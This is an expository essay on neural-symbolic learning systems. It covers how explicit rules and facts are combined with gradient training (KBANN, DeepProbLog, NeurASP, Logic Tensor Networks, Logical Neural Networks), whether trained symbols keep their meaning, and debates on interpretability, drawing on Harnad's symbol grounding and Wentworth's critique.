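# Interpretability of neural-symbolic systems that keep explicit rules and facts under gradient training

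## Rules, facts and gradient descent in one system

A neural-symbolic system combines a trained neural network with explicit symbols, facts or rules. The network usually handles raw input such as images or text, and the symbols hold knowledge people can already write down, such as traffic law, the definition of addition, or how kinship terms combine. Researchers have built such systems since the 1990s. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) describes their usual motive as overcoming weaknesses in purely neural models, which need a lot of data, often fail outside the conditions they were trained in, and offer no precise mechanism for finding reliable explanations. Hopes are highest for better explanations, because people can read the rules directly.

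It is less obvious whether a rule is still worth reading after training. Gradient descent trains neural networks by changing numbers. A rule such as "stop for pedestrians" contains no numbers, so designers have to add them, and they have done so in quite different places.

### Predicates, facts and rules

A predicate is a named property or relation that can hold of things. The predicate pedestrian(x) holds of a scene x if there is a pedestrian in it, and parent(x, y) holds of two people if x is a parent of y. A fact is a statement that a predicate holds of particular things, such as parent(ann, bob). A rule is a statement that a conclusion holds whenever certain conditions hold. Many of these systems borrow the notation of the programming language Prolog, which puts the conclusion first, then the sign ":-" for "if", then the conditions, with commas for "and":

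`grandparent(x, z) :- parent(x, y), parent(y, z).`

This rule derives grandparent(ann, cal) from parent(ann, bob) and parent(bob, cal). It applies to any other such chain of people because x, y and z are variables. Logic with variables that range over objects is called first-order logic. Propositional logic has no such variables, only whole statements that are true or false, and some neural-symbolic systems can handle only propositional logic.

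A small driving problem will serve as the running example. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, simplify it from a collection of dashcam images. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light:

`stop(x) :- pedestrian(x).`
`stop(x) :- red_light(x).`

Two rules with the same conclusion amount to an "or". Strictly, they only give grounds for stopping. To conclude that the car may go, one must add that there are no other reasons to stop. Marconato and colleagues do this by writing the rule as "if and only if". Prolog and related languages do it by convention, treating whatever the program cannot derive as false.

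People can't enter the facts for pedestrian(x) by hand, because every x is a new image. A neural network has to compute them from pixels, which makes pedestrian a learned predicate. A given predicate is one whose facts people enter or take from a database, as a genealogist might with parent. The same predicate can be given in one system and learned in another. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a kinship task in which a network extracts relations such as parent and sister from a short text, and rules then combine them to work out how two people are related.

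Training data for such tasks often contain only the final answer, such as the relation between the two people or whether the car should stop. Labels for the intermediate predicates are called concept supervision. They are expensive because someone has to mark the pedestrians and the lights in every image, so most systems are trained without them.

### Why a true-or-false rule gives no gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each of its simple units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next units. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient lists, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards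 from the output. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

Suppose the network gives 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. A classical stop rule accepts only true or false, so the system must round these values. The red light becomes true, the pedestrian becomes false, and the rule outputs stop. If a small change in a weight lowers 0.9 to 0.89, the rounded value stays the same. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the rounding threshold, where the answer jumps and no slope exists. If the decision was wrong, gradient descent can't determine which weights to correct. This is what van Krieken means by saying that discrete computation has no useful gradient.

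There are two broad remedies. One replaces true and false with truth values, numbers from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and replaces "or" with an arithmetic formula that agrees with the classical "or" at 0 and 1. Logics of this kind are called fuzzy, and they offer many formulas for the same word. Three of those that van Krieken tabulates behave as follows when a = 0.9 stands for the red light and b = 0.2 for the pedestrian:

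| Formula for "a or b" | Truth value of "stop" | Slope for red light | Slope for pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| min(a + b, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three match the logician's "or", but they would train the network differently. The maximum corrects only the stronger of the two reasons, while the capped sum corrects neither because the rule already counts as fully satisfied.

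The other remedy leaves the rule classical and treats the network's outputs as probabilities. In each possible situation the car either must stop or need not, and the probability that it must stop changes smoothly. If the two predicates are independent, that probability is 0.18 (both hold) plus 0.72 (red light only) plus 0.02 (pedestrian only), or 0.92. This matches the middle row of the table, but the agreement is partly luck. The redundant condition "a red light or a red light" correctly has probability 0.9, whereas the fuzzy formula a + b − ab gives 0.99. Marconato and colleagues list as a drawback of fuzzy logic that logically equivalent rules can become different functions, which does not happen with probabilities.

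### Four places for the rules

Using numbers between 0 and 1 makes it possible to train a network and a rule together. The designer must still choose where to put the rule in the system, and that choice determines how training can affect it.

An early approach was to build the network from the rules. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) presented a system called KBANN that turns each conclusion into a unit and each condition into a link. The rules must be propositional, and KBANN sets the starting weights so that the untrained network gives the same answers as the rules. For an "or", each link gets a weight of 4 and the unit subtracts 2 from its total. A stop unit built this way receives 4 − 2 = 2 when there is one reason to stop and −2 when there is none, which its S-shaped curve turns into about 0.88 and 0.12. Backpropagation can then change all of these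 weights, along with those of extra links that KBANN adds in case the rules are incomplete. Unless the designer freezes the stop unit, it may no longer compute an "or" after training.

Towell and Shavlik wanted training to be able to change their rules, because the rules were often wrong. In one task, the network had to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The starting rules, which came from the biological literature, classified none of the 106 examples as promoters, although 53 were. Networks that started from these rules still generalised better after training than networks that learned from the examples alone.

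Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, also build the rules into the network's structure, with one neuron for every proposition and one for every "and", "or" or "not". They constrain the weights so that gradient descent can change how much each condition counts towards the conclusion, but not which connective a neuron computes.

A rule can instead sit in a separate layer that works on the network's outputs. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends a probabilistic version of Prolog by letting neural networks supply the probabilities of some facts. One of its examples is a game with the same form as the stop rule, in which a player wins if at least one of two coins shows heads or if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The training examples are labelled only as wins or losses. Gradient descent adjusts both the network that recognises heads in a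 picture of a coin and the proportion of red balls, which the program marks as learnable, but it cannot change the rule for winning.

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) divides the work in the same way, but writes the rules in answer set programming, a logic language well suited to puzzles and constraints, and passes them to an existing solver. In its Sudoku experiment, a network trained on 15 pictures of boards read only 15% of new boards without error. Applying the rules of Sudoku, which are fixed and separate from the network, to its outputs raised the figure to 71%. One extra line of code adapted the system to a variant in which cells a knight's move apart cannot hold the same digit, without retraining the network.

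The third place is the loss, where training adds a penalty when the network's outputs break the rule, for example by giving a high probability to both "pedestrian" and "go". The semantic loss bases this penalty on probabilities, while Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy truth values. Gradient descent may change any weight in the network but leaves the rule as written. The network has to learn to follow the rule, and can learn this incompletely. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it, and note that a penalty permits trade-offs and guarantees nothing about future inputs. The semantic loss is also limited to propositional rules, while DeepProbLog works with first-order ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*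 (2024).

The two penalty methods differ in whether they use the rule after training. With the semantic loss, the network alone makes the decision. According to Marconato and colleagues, Logic Tensor Networks use the rule again to choose the final answer, though the result can still be inconsistent with it. A system can also fit more than one category. NeurASP acted as a penalty when Yang and colleagues also used it to train a network to solve Sudoku puzzles, then removed the rules for the test. The network completed 66.5% of boards correctly, compared with 29.1% for the same network trained without rules.

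In all these cases a person supplies the rule, but in the fourth arrangement training has to find it, and the rule exists only as a pattern in the learned weights. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) describes two such systems. ∂ILP (differentiable inductive logic programming) generates candidate rules from templates and gives them weights. It then derives conclusions from the known facts and adjusts the weights until those conclusions match the correct ones. Neural LP starts from very general rules and scores them with matrix arithmetic, in which "and" becomes a product and "or" a sum. DRUM is a later system in the same line. Given a database of parent facts and some examples of grandparents, a system like these should end up with most of its weight on the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Gradient descent can change only how much each candidate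 counts, while the facts, the predicate names and the general form of the candidates stay fixed. After training, someone reads off the heavily weighted candidates as rules.

### Only the neural part needs gradients

Training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, but this does not by itself require differentiating the reasoning procedure. The belief that the reasoning component must itself be differentiable is common, even among specialists. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) write in *EM-NeSy* that the leading models require it, while Marra and colleagues list the belief as a misconception in a November 2026 paper.

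The DPNL method of Valentin and colleagues illustrates the difference. It works through partly specified situations and passes each to an "oracle", any procedure that returns one of three verdicts: the conclusion certainly follows, it certainly does not, or the case is undecided. For the stop rule, the verdict is "undecided" when nothing is specified. If the red light is true, the car must stop whatever the pedestrian value is, so the whole probability of 0.9 counts towards stopping. If the red light is false, the case is still undecided, so the search splits on the pedestrian, and the branch with a pedestrian adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total is 0.92, as before. The verdicts and the search have no slopes, but the total is r + (1 − r)p, where r and p are the network's outputs for the red light and the pedestrian. This expression has a slope of 0.8 in r and 0.1 in p. In general, the probability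 of an answer is a sum of products of network outputs, however crude the procedure that selects the products.

Seibt and colleagues don't need even that expression. They use any inference program, exact or approximate, to revise the network's probabilities given the label. If the label is "stop", the probability of a red light rises from 0.9 to 0.9/0.92, about 0.98, and that of a pedestrian rises from 0.2 to about 0.22. The network is then trained on these revised probabilities as if a person had supplied them, and gradients run through the network alone. They prove that when the inference is exact, the resulting gradient is identical to the one obtained by differentiating through the rule. In the running example, the slope of the loss with respect to the red-light output is −0.87 with both methods.

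Other methods rely less on differentiation. In abductive learning, a logic program revises the network's facts until they fit the label. If the right answer was "go", the rule excludes both a pedestrian and a red light, so the network trains on "no" for both. Others run a discrete solver several times on slightly altered inputs and estimate a gradient from the differences between its solutions. The drawback of these substitutes, as Marra and colleagues note, is that approximate inference changes the learning signal and may weaken its guarantees. Exact inference has a different drawback, because the number of situations to consider can grow exponentially with the number of predicates. The substitutes let designers choose their reasoning software freely, including solvers that were never meant for use with neural networks.

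### Meaning, explanation and closeness to neural networks

The names in a rule are chosen before training, but their meaning can change during it. Part of a symbol's meaning is its logical role, which is what follows from it and what it follows from. Another part is its reference, the thing or property it tracks in the world. Training can damage one without affecting the other. In KBANN, the weights that encode the logical role can change. In DeepProbLog, the rule that leads from red_light to stop stays fixed, but the network determines which images count as red lights, and labels that record only "stop" or "go" may not be enough to make it pick out the intended images.

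Much of the argument for these systems depends on whether their decisions can be explained accurately. If a car uses an explicit rule to stop at red lights, the rule and the red light explain why it stopped. Marra and colleagues regard such an explanation as faithful to the symbolic computation, but it does not show how the network classified the light as red. A network trained with semantic loss has no symbolic step after training that could serve as an explanation. For Neural LP and related systems, the question is whether the rules people read from the weights describe what the model computes.

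These systems differ in how far they are still neural networks. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues describe the field as one in which a neural network does both the learning and the reasoning. Manhaeve and colleagues deliberately did the reverse and added networks to a logic language. A trained KBANN network is an ordinary neural network, and runs like one, despite its unusual starting point. Gradient descent does not change the rules in NeurASP, but the system has to call a solver throughout training, and Yang and colleagues cut their Sudoku data from a million examples to 63,000 because the full set would have taken too long.

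## What it would be for a trained symbol to keep its meaning

A symbol such as red_light has a logical role, a reference, and a name, the English words that a person reads in the rule. The symbol's "meaning" may refer to any of the three. Training preserves the meaning that matters to a reader if the role and the reference both still fit the name afterwards.

A simple test pulls the three apart. Replace every name in the stop program with a random string, using the same string wherever the same name occurs and different strings for different names:

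`g17(x) :- g42(x).`
`g17(x) :- g08(x).`

The network output that used to supply red_light now supplies g08. With 0.9 for g08 and 0.2 for g42, the probability of g17 is 0.92, just as it was for stop. The gradients are also the same, so gradient descent makes the same changes to the same weights. This is true of any such program, because an inference step only checks whether two symbols are the same, and the replacement preserves which symbols match and which differ. The old and new programs therefore derive the same conclusions under different names.

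A symbol's name doesn't affect what the system computes. Language models are different because words are part of their input. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, points to examples where merely changing the naming convention dramatically affected how well such models reasoned.

Renaming the symbols changes neither their logical role nor their reference. g17 still follows from g08, and if red lights raised the output for red_light, they now raise the output for g08. But a symbol's role does not determine its reference. The two conditions in the stop program have the same role, so a network that classified all pedestrians as red lights and all red lights as pedestrians would still stop whenever it should.

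Adding more structure only partly fixes a symbol's meaning. D'Avila Garcez describes a relation that a network can learn either from pictures of block towers or from pairs of handwritten digits. "Taller than" and "larger than" obey the same rule: if the relation holds between A and B, and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. D'Avila Garcez considers this an advantage because a rule learned in one domain can be reused in the other. But "smaller than" obeys the rule too, so a system that had learned the relation backwards would still satisfy it. The digit images don't show which digit is larger, so the direction has to come from somewhere else, such as labels.

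### Hopeful names and the dictionary problem

Distrust of names in programs dates to at least 1976, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who called a piece of code UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes his advice to call it G0034 instead and see whether anyone can still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in a summary for programmers, explains that they describe what one would like a program to do rather than what it does, and adds that McDermott admitted to the fault himself.

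McDermott's targets included the semantic network, a store of concepts joined by named links. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). McDermott suggested renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 and checking whether the programmer still admired the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* extends the test by replacing every name, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell from this whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers, and the program could not restore the deleted names.

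A symbol's meaning is easier to recover when the symbol is connected to a camera. Someone who came across g08 without its label could show the system thousands of street scenes, note when the output rises, and work out a name for it. That name might turn out to be "red light or brake light", which would be worth knowing. The same experiment was impossible with HAPPINESS, because the program connected that symbol only to other symbols.

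In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked what it would take to connect symbols to anything other than more symbols. He defined a symbol system as a set of tokens that explicit rules combine purely by their shape, where the whole can be given a systematic interpretation. That interpretation is "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads, as it is for the words in a book. Harnad compared such a system to someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters and never to what they stand for. Adding rules to a program likewise relates its symbols to each other without connecting them to what they stand for.

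The usual reply at the time was that symbols acquire meaning once the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this phrase concealed nearly the whole problem. He proposed giving each basic category a detector, usually learned, for the features that reliably distinguish its members from anything they might be confused with. He considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning these features. The category names would be the elementary symbols, and strings of symbols would describe further categories in the form "An X is a Y that is Z". For example, a zebra might be described as a horse that has stripes.

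DeepProbLog and NeurASP come close to this plan because each uses a neural network to supply named predicates to a set of rules. But they keep the rules in a separate module, whereas Harnad wanted the symbolic part to develop from the detectors. His criterion for a detector is still useful for them. A red_light predicate refers to the right thing if it distinguishes traffic lights from the brake lights and neon signs the car will encounter.

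Harnad was modelling the mind and wanted meaning that belonged to the system itself. For an engineer inspecting a car's decisions, borrowed meaning is good enough, provided the symbol tracks what its English name leads the engineer to expect.

Harnad's definition also helps identify what the units of an ordinary network lack. He accepted that a network's internal states can be interpreted one at a time but, following Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, denied that they combine and recombine under a syntax that has a systematic interpretation. A unit that responds to trees therefore has a reference but very little logical role, while McDermott's HAPPINESS had a logical role but no reference.

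### Wentworth's argument that labels mislead

In 2022 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, turned these doubts against the common view that logical, probabilistic and causal models are easier to interpret than neural networks. His example was a small causal diagram of the kind found in the work of Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. It looks as though anyone can understand this model at a glance. Wentworth's argument that they can't has three premises and a conclusion:

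1. The mathematics of the model ignores its labels. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
2. To interpret a model is to match its internal variables to things in the world. A success with a neural network would be to find a neuron that responds reliably to trees.
3. It is no easier to check this match for a node labelled "tree" than for a neuron, because the label is not evidence of what the node tracks.
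4. Logical models are therefore no more interpretable than neural networks.

Wentworth saw an advantage in unlabelled networks, because their users can see that they don't know what the units mean, whereas a node labelled "sprinkler" makes it easy to assume they do.

Premise 1, the renaming test, is mathematically correct, but critics objected that it leaves out where the labels come from. Data often arrive already labelled. A column in a weather record is headed "rain" because someone measured rainfall, so a model fitted to that column is a model of a known process. Without the heading, the numbers would be the same, but nobody would know what they measured. Engineers can also decide how a symbol connects to the input, for example by taking "season" from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve.

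Wentworth replied that human design does not guarantee that variables match what they supposedly represent, even in ordinary software. Mismatches develop in large hand-written programs, and he thought many familiar bugs could be described this way. For example, a field called customer_age might store the customer's age on the day they signed up. He granted that, for a system of a given size, the problem is much more severe when an automatic process generates the system. A critic answered that this concedes the argument, since systems with less of the problem are more interpretable. Wentworth considered the comparison unfair because nobody can write by hand a logical system that does what deep learning does. A logical system for the same tasks would also have to generate much of its own structure, and the problem would return.

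Other critics rejected premise 2, because knowing how the parts of a model combine is already a kind of understanding. An analyst might recognise that part of a network computes a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and replace it with a standard routine without knowing what the signal represents. Another example was a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth would not call this detector interpretable, because people who treat its output as a sign of trees will make mistakes.

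That seems too strict. The name "tree" is misleading here, but a reader of the code knows exactly when it will mislead, and few people know this about a trained image classifier. Part of the dispute is over the word "interpretable". Wentworth ties it to what a symbol refers to, while his critics also apply it to the symbol's logical role. That role can be informative by itself. Someone who reads the stop program learns that the car has two possible reasons to stop, either of which is enough. This is true even if red_light also responds to brake lights.

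The objection to premise 3 was that explicit structure narrows what a system can compute. A model that reaches its answers by a fixed inference procedure has less room for unexpected computation than a network whose weights can implement almost anything. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing probabilistic inference over a huge diagram, they would count this as great progress, even if every node were still unexplained. With a model built as a diagram, they would know this from the start. Wentworth partly accepted the objection, but he pointed out that the diagram without its inference procedure is a circuit much like a neural network, and that both limit which parts can affect which others.

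In an exchange about neural-symbolic methods, Wentworth argued more sharply that dividing a system into modules is of limited use if nobody reliably knows what the symbols passed between them mean. Wentworth added that training a network to produce a symbol for certain inputs does not make the symbol mean what its designers intended. The reply was that a symbol can refer to the right thing before anyone has verified that it does, and that a principled account of how to train such systems, together with experiments, might justify confidence in the reference without reverse-engineering the network.

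Premise 3 also conflates finding a representation with testing it. In an ordinary network, researchers first have to discover where red lights are represented, if they are represented anywhere in particular, and the representation may change in the next training run. A neural-symbolic system has an output that is supposed to be the truth value of red_light. Engineers can collect 500 scenes with a red traffic light and 500 with only brake lights, and count how often the output is above one half in each set. Wentworth is right that the label does not make a good result more likely, but it does give engineers a definite claim to test and a place to test it. Very large models of either kind may have too many such claims for people to check, an objection that several of the critics shared with him.

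### Symbols as a shared language

A symbol's name can be useful to the person who reads it even if it has no effect on inference. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, distinguish the symbols a system might use in its internal reasoning from those that people and the system use to communicate. Their case for symbols rests on communication, so it holds whatever the system reasons with. The renaming test doesn't count against it, because nobody could ask a system about pedestrians, or give it advice about them, in a vocabulary of random strings.

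In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez argue that the shared language should be formal logic, because natural language is too informal and ambiguous. In their method, a user puts logical questions to a trained network, judges the answers, and adds rules that the network must satisfy in further training. The rules enter the loss through Logic Tensor Networks, so the user inspects and corrects the network in the same notation.

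Wagner and d'Avila Garcez demonstrate the method on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Its internal layers have no predicates called "striped" or "belongs to the horse family", so the researchers made one for each concept by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input. They trained each probe on 150 images that show the concept and 150 that don't, and used its output as the predicate's truth value. Across 3,000 photographs, the rule that a striped member of the horse family is a zebra had a truth value of 0.98.

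Wagner and d'Avila Garcez next tried a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with a striped brown coat. The network classified it as a zebra, and the probes showed that it had registered both the stripes and the horse family. They supposed that a user wanted a different answer, and added a rule that a striped member of the horse family is not a zebra unless it is black and white. Five iterations of retraining raised the rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94. For the quagga picture, "zebra" then had a truth value of 0.08, and "striped and in the horse family" had a truth value of 0.97. At least for this image, the correction changed the classification as intended and left the concepts behind it in place.

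This is a partial answer to Wentworth. The people in the demonstration could state what they had found, disagree with it and change it, which would have been hard with unlabelled activations. But the predicate for stripes refers to stripes only as far as 300 chosen images taught a probe to recognise them. The probes were also added from outside to read the network, and GoogLeNet's original classifications did not pass through them. A truth value of 0.98 shows that the class "zebra" goes together with the two concepts across the photographs, but it is weaker evidence that the network relied on those concepts to reach its answer.

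A shared language also does not settle who is right. Zoologists class the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so the network's first answer was defensible. The added rule made the network use the word the way the user does.

The field's vocabulary can obscure how much work remains. In Logic Tensor Networks, "grounding" means assigning numbers and functions to symbols, which logicians call "interpretation". Every predicate has a grounding in this sense before training starts, when its network still has random weights. Assigning a function to a symbol does not solve Harnad's problem of how the symbol gets connected to the right things in the world.

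Wagner and d'Avila Garcez recognise this difficulty and mention reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the rules using concepts that people did not intend. They expect repeated checks by users to reduce the risk. In his 2025 article, d'Avila Garcez is more guarded. He writes that extracting symbolic knowledge from a network is only an attempt to make sense of the network, and that representing the real world is much harder. Repeated rounds of extraction, measurement and feedback may bring the system closer to representing the world, but he does not guarantee it.

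### Given and learned predicates

Symbols can acquire their reference in quite different ways, although much of this dispute treats them as a single class. In parent(ann, bob), an entry copied from a register of births, parent is a given predicate. Its reference depends on how people entered the data, including what the registrar counted as a parent, what documents the family showed, and whether the clerk copied the names correctly. If someone renames parent to g05, the link to the register remains, and comparing the renamed entry with the register would restore the name. Gradient descent leaves the entry as it is, so training cannot change what the predicate refers to.

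The reference can still fail if a database merges one register that includes adoptive parents with another that leaves them out, because the merged predicate then fits neither convention. Wentworth described this sort of mismatch in ordinary software. Finding it takes patience, but the method is familiar and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Someone looks up the source of the entry, reads the instructions the registrars worked from, and corrects the record.

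A learned predicate gets its reference from training. The images, labels, loss and starting weights all contribute, and any update can shift the reference without changing the program's text. In the kinship task where a network extracts parent from a short story, the rule for grandparent is the one a genealogist would use, but the network might have learned to count "looked after him" as evidence of parenthood. No written convention defines what the network counts as a parent, so the only way to find out is to test it on examples. The results apply to examples like those tested. A red_light predicate that does well on a thousand daytime scenes may do badly at night.

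The labels used in training affect how much of a predicate's meaning is left open. In concept supervision, a person marks the red lights in a set of images, which gives a learned predicate something like the entries behind a given one. The network has to generalise to other images. When the only labels are "stop" and "go", training shapes the predicate to produce right decisions, and people have specified the predicate's own job only by choosing its name. Some of Wentworth's critics argued that the real advantage of structured models depends on how far each part was optimised for a job that people had defined, rather than the whole system being optimised for its final result.

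A predicate defined by a rule inherits its reference from the predicates in the rule, along with any faults. The predicate grandparent needs no data of its own, because its rule defines it through parent. If both parent facts are correct and the rule is intact, the derived fact is correct. Suppose a network gets each parent fact right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. Both facts are then right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), even though the rule never fails. If the parent facts were carefully checked entries from a register, we could rely on the same rule almost completely.

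Wentworth's third premise is therefore false for given predicates, where checking a match only requires good records. It is nearly true for learned predicates, although engineers at least know which output to test and what it should track. His reply about unfair comparisons also largely holds, because nobody can enter by hand the facts about every image a car will encounter. The sprinkler diagram can contain both kinds of predicate. If "season" comes from a calendar and "wet" from a network that processes photographs of the pavement, we can check "season" by looking at the date but need a test set to check "wet", even though the two nodes look the same in the diagram.

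## Keeping logical connectives intact while weights change

DeepProbLog and NeurASP keep the "or" in the stop program, its only connective, as text that gradient descent cannot change. KBANN represents it as a unit that starts with a weight of 4 for each condition and subtracts 2 from the total. If training cuts the pedestrian's weight to 1, a pedestrian alone produces 1 − 2 = −1, which the S-shaped curve turns into about 0.27, so the car drives on. If training leaves both weights at 4 but raises the subtracted number to 6, the unit becomes an "and", because one condition alone no longer brings the total above zero.

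A connective's truth table gives its output for every combination of true and false inputs. A unit is still an "or" by this standard if it outputs true when at least one input is true and false when all inputs are false.

### Reading rules back out of KBANN

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes how to read the corrected rules out of a trained KBANN network. The method assumes that every trained unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so it acts as a rule. It also assumes that "training does not significantly alter the meaning of units", so the new rules can keep the old names.

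The method, called MofN, works on one unit at a time. It groups links with similar weights, sets every weight in a group to the group's average, and discards groups too weak to affect the unit. It then freezes the weights, retrains the threshold subtracted from each unit's input, and writes each unit out as a rule. In one example, a unit has three links with a weight of 6.1 and four with a weight of 1.1. The four weak links add up to 4.4, which can't make up for a missing strong link, so MofN drops them. The resulting rule is "at least two of these three conditions".

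A rule of the form "at least M of N" is an "and" when M equals N and an "or" when M is 1. A rule such as "two of three" is neither. MofN works out from the trained weights which rule a unit now computes, so the unit doesn't have to remain an "and" or an "or" during training. The method does assume that the unit's name is still correct.

The DNA task shows how much a connective can change. A promoter has two sites where an enzyme binds, about 35 and 10 bases before the start of the gene, named minus35 and minus10 in the original rules. The rules required each site to match one of four patterns exactly, so each pattern was an "and" over several bases. Real promoters vary too much for exact matching. Three of the bases in the minus10 patterns each occur about 85% of the time, so if they vary independently, all three occur in only about 61% of promoters.

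After training, the "and" had become a points system that accepted partial matches. One extracted rule for minus35 awards 4 points for each of five favourable bases and 1.5 for each of three others, subtracts 1.5 for each of five unfavourable ones, and requires a total above 10. Three of the best bases are enough unless unfavourable ones elsewhere lower the score too far. Another symbol, conformation, stood for the twist of the DNA and was originally a necessary condition for a promoter, but the extracted promoter rule mentions only minus10 and minus35. Towell and Shavlik saw this as a correction to the biology, partly because other learning methods also made little or no use of the conformation rules.

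### How well the KBANN assumption held up

In an earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik wrote that almost every method of rule extraction assumes stable meanings. They gave only informal evidence for this assumption in the 1993 article, where they said they had examined trained networks and usually found the meanings "quite stable". They also cited 1986 work by Richard Sutton suggesting that this may not be true in general. The article does not report how far any unit had moved.

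They did measure how well the extracted rules performed. On new promoter examples, the rules were about as accurate as the networks, with no statistically significant difference. The extracted rules also outperformed rules from three methods that didn't use neural networks. A second task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene's sequence. On that task the extracted rules did slightly better than the networks, probably because extraction removed weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

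The rules also gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the promoter examples used in training and 93% of the splice-junction examples. When the network was wrong, agreement was only 10% for promoters and 31% for splice junctions, so the rules usually did not reproduce the mistakes that someone might read them to understand.

None of these figures measures whether the names still fit. If the minus35 unit had come to respond to a different stretch of DNA, a good extraction method would still have produced accurate rules that matched the network, but under a misleading name. The rules themselves are better evidence because their conditions are bases at numbered positions, which are given, not learned, so a biologist can see exactly what minus35 now responds to. Towell and Shavlik report that the extracted rules generally confirmed the importance of the bases in the original rules. The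 same check would not work for a red_light unit whose inputs are the pixels of a camera image.

Towell and Shavlik also ran a more controlled test on the MONKS problems, artificial classification tasks whose correct rules are known. They damaged the rules before building the network, for example by deleting a condition or adding an unnecessary one, and checked whether training and extraction would repair them. In the first problem, MofN recovered the original rules in four of five cases and added some useless conditions in the fifth. The second problem requires exactly two of six features to be present. In 7 of the 15 damaged versions, the network could not learn its training data. In the other eight, MofN extracted the correct rules. Training can repair a damaged connective, but a bad starting rule can also leave the network stuck in a state that small weight changes can't get it out of.

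According to the article, meanings can shift when the rules lack a term that the task requires, because training modifies the existing terms to cover the gap. Suppose a KBANN network for driving has units for pedestrians and red lights but none for roadworks, and the training data include cars that stop for roadworks. Training may strengthen the weak extra links from traffic cones to the red_light unit. The network would then stop correctly at roadworks, but the extracted rule would give a red light as the reason. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the system should at least flag such rules for review, and that the proper remedy was to add units.

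### One neuron for each connective

Riegel and colleagues point out that KBANN's neurons don't necessarily remain logic gates, and they designed Logical Neural Networks (LNNs) partly in response. In an LNN, the formula "pedestrian or red_light" takes three neurons, one for each proposition and one for the "or". In the first-order version, each neuron also has a table with a row for every object or combination of objects it applies to.

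Each neuron in a logical neural network (LNN) outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. The designer chooses a threshold α above one half. Values of at least α count as true and values of at most 1 − α as false. With α = 0.8, the bounds [0.9, 1] mean true, [0, 0.1] mean false, and [0, 1] mean nothing is known. An LNN can therefore leave a statement unknown where Prolog would treat it as false. A lower bound above the upper bound is a contradiction.

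The weighted "or" of inputs x₁ to xₙ is

`f(1 − β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)`

where f replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The weight wᵢ determines how much the i-th condition counts, and β determines how hard the "or" is to satisfy. If β and all the weights are 1, this is the capped sum min(a + b, 1). An "and" uses the same arithmetic on how far each input falls short of 1, and has the formula f(β − w₁(1 − x₁) − … − wₙ(1 − xₙ)).

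A stop gate with β = 1.4 and both weights at 1.5 outputs f(−0.4 + 1.5r + 1.5p), where r and p are the truth values of the red light and the pedestrian. If a van hides the pavement, the pedestrian has bounds [0, 1], while the red light might have bounds [0.9, 1]. The lower bounds then give −0.4 + 1.35 + 0 = 0.95, and the upper bounds give more than 1, which f cuts to 1. The formula "the car must stop" therefore has bounds [0.95, 1], even though the pedestrian is still unknown. This calculation, from the conditions to the formula, is the upward pass.

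In the downward pass, the network solves the same equation for one of the inputs. Suppose the car certainly had to stop, so the "or" has a lower bound of 1, and the upper bound for a pedestrian is 0.1. The truth value of the red light must then be at least (1.4 − 0.15)/1.5, or about 0.83, which counts as true. Logicians call this disjunctive syllogism, which means that if one of two things holds and it isn't the first, it must be the second. An ordinary network trained to predict "stop" from the two conditions can't infer one condition from the output and the other condition.

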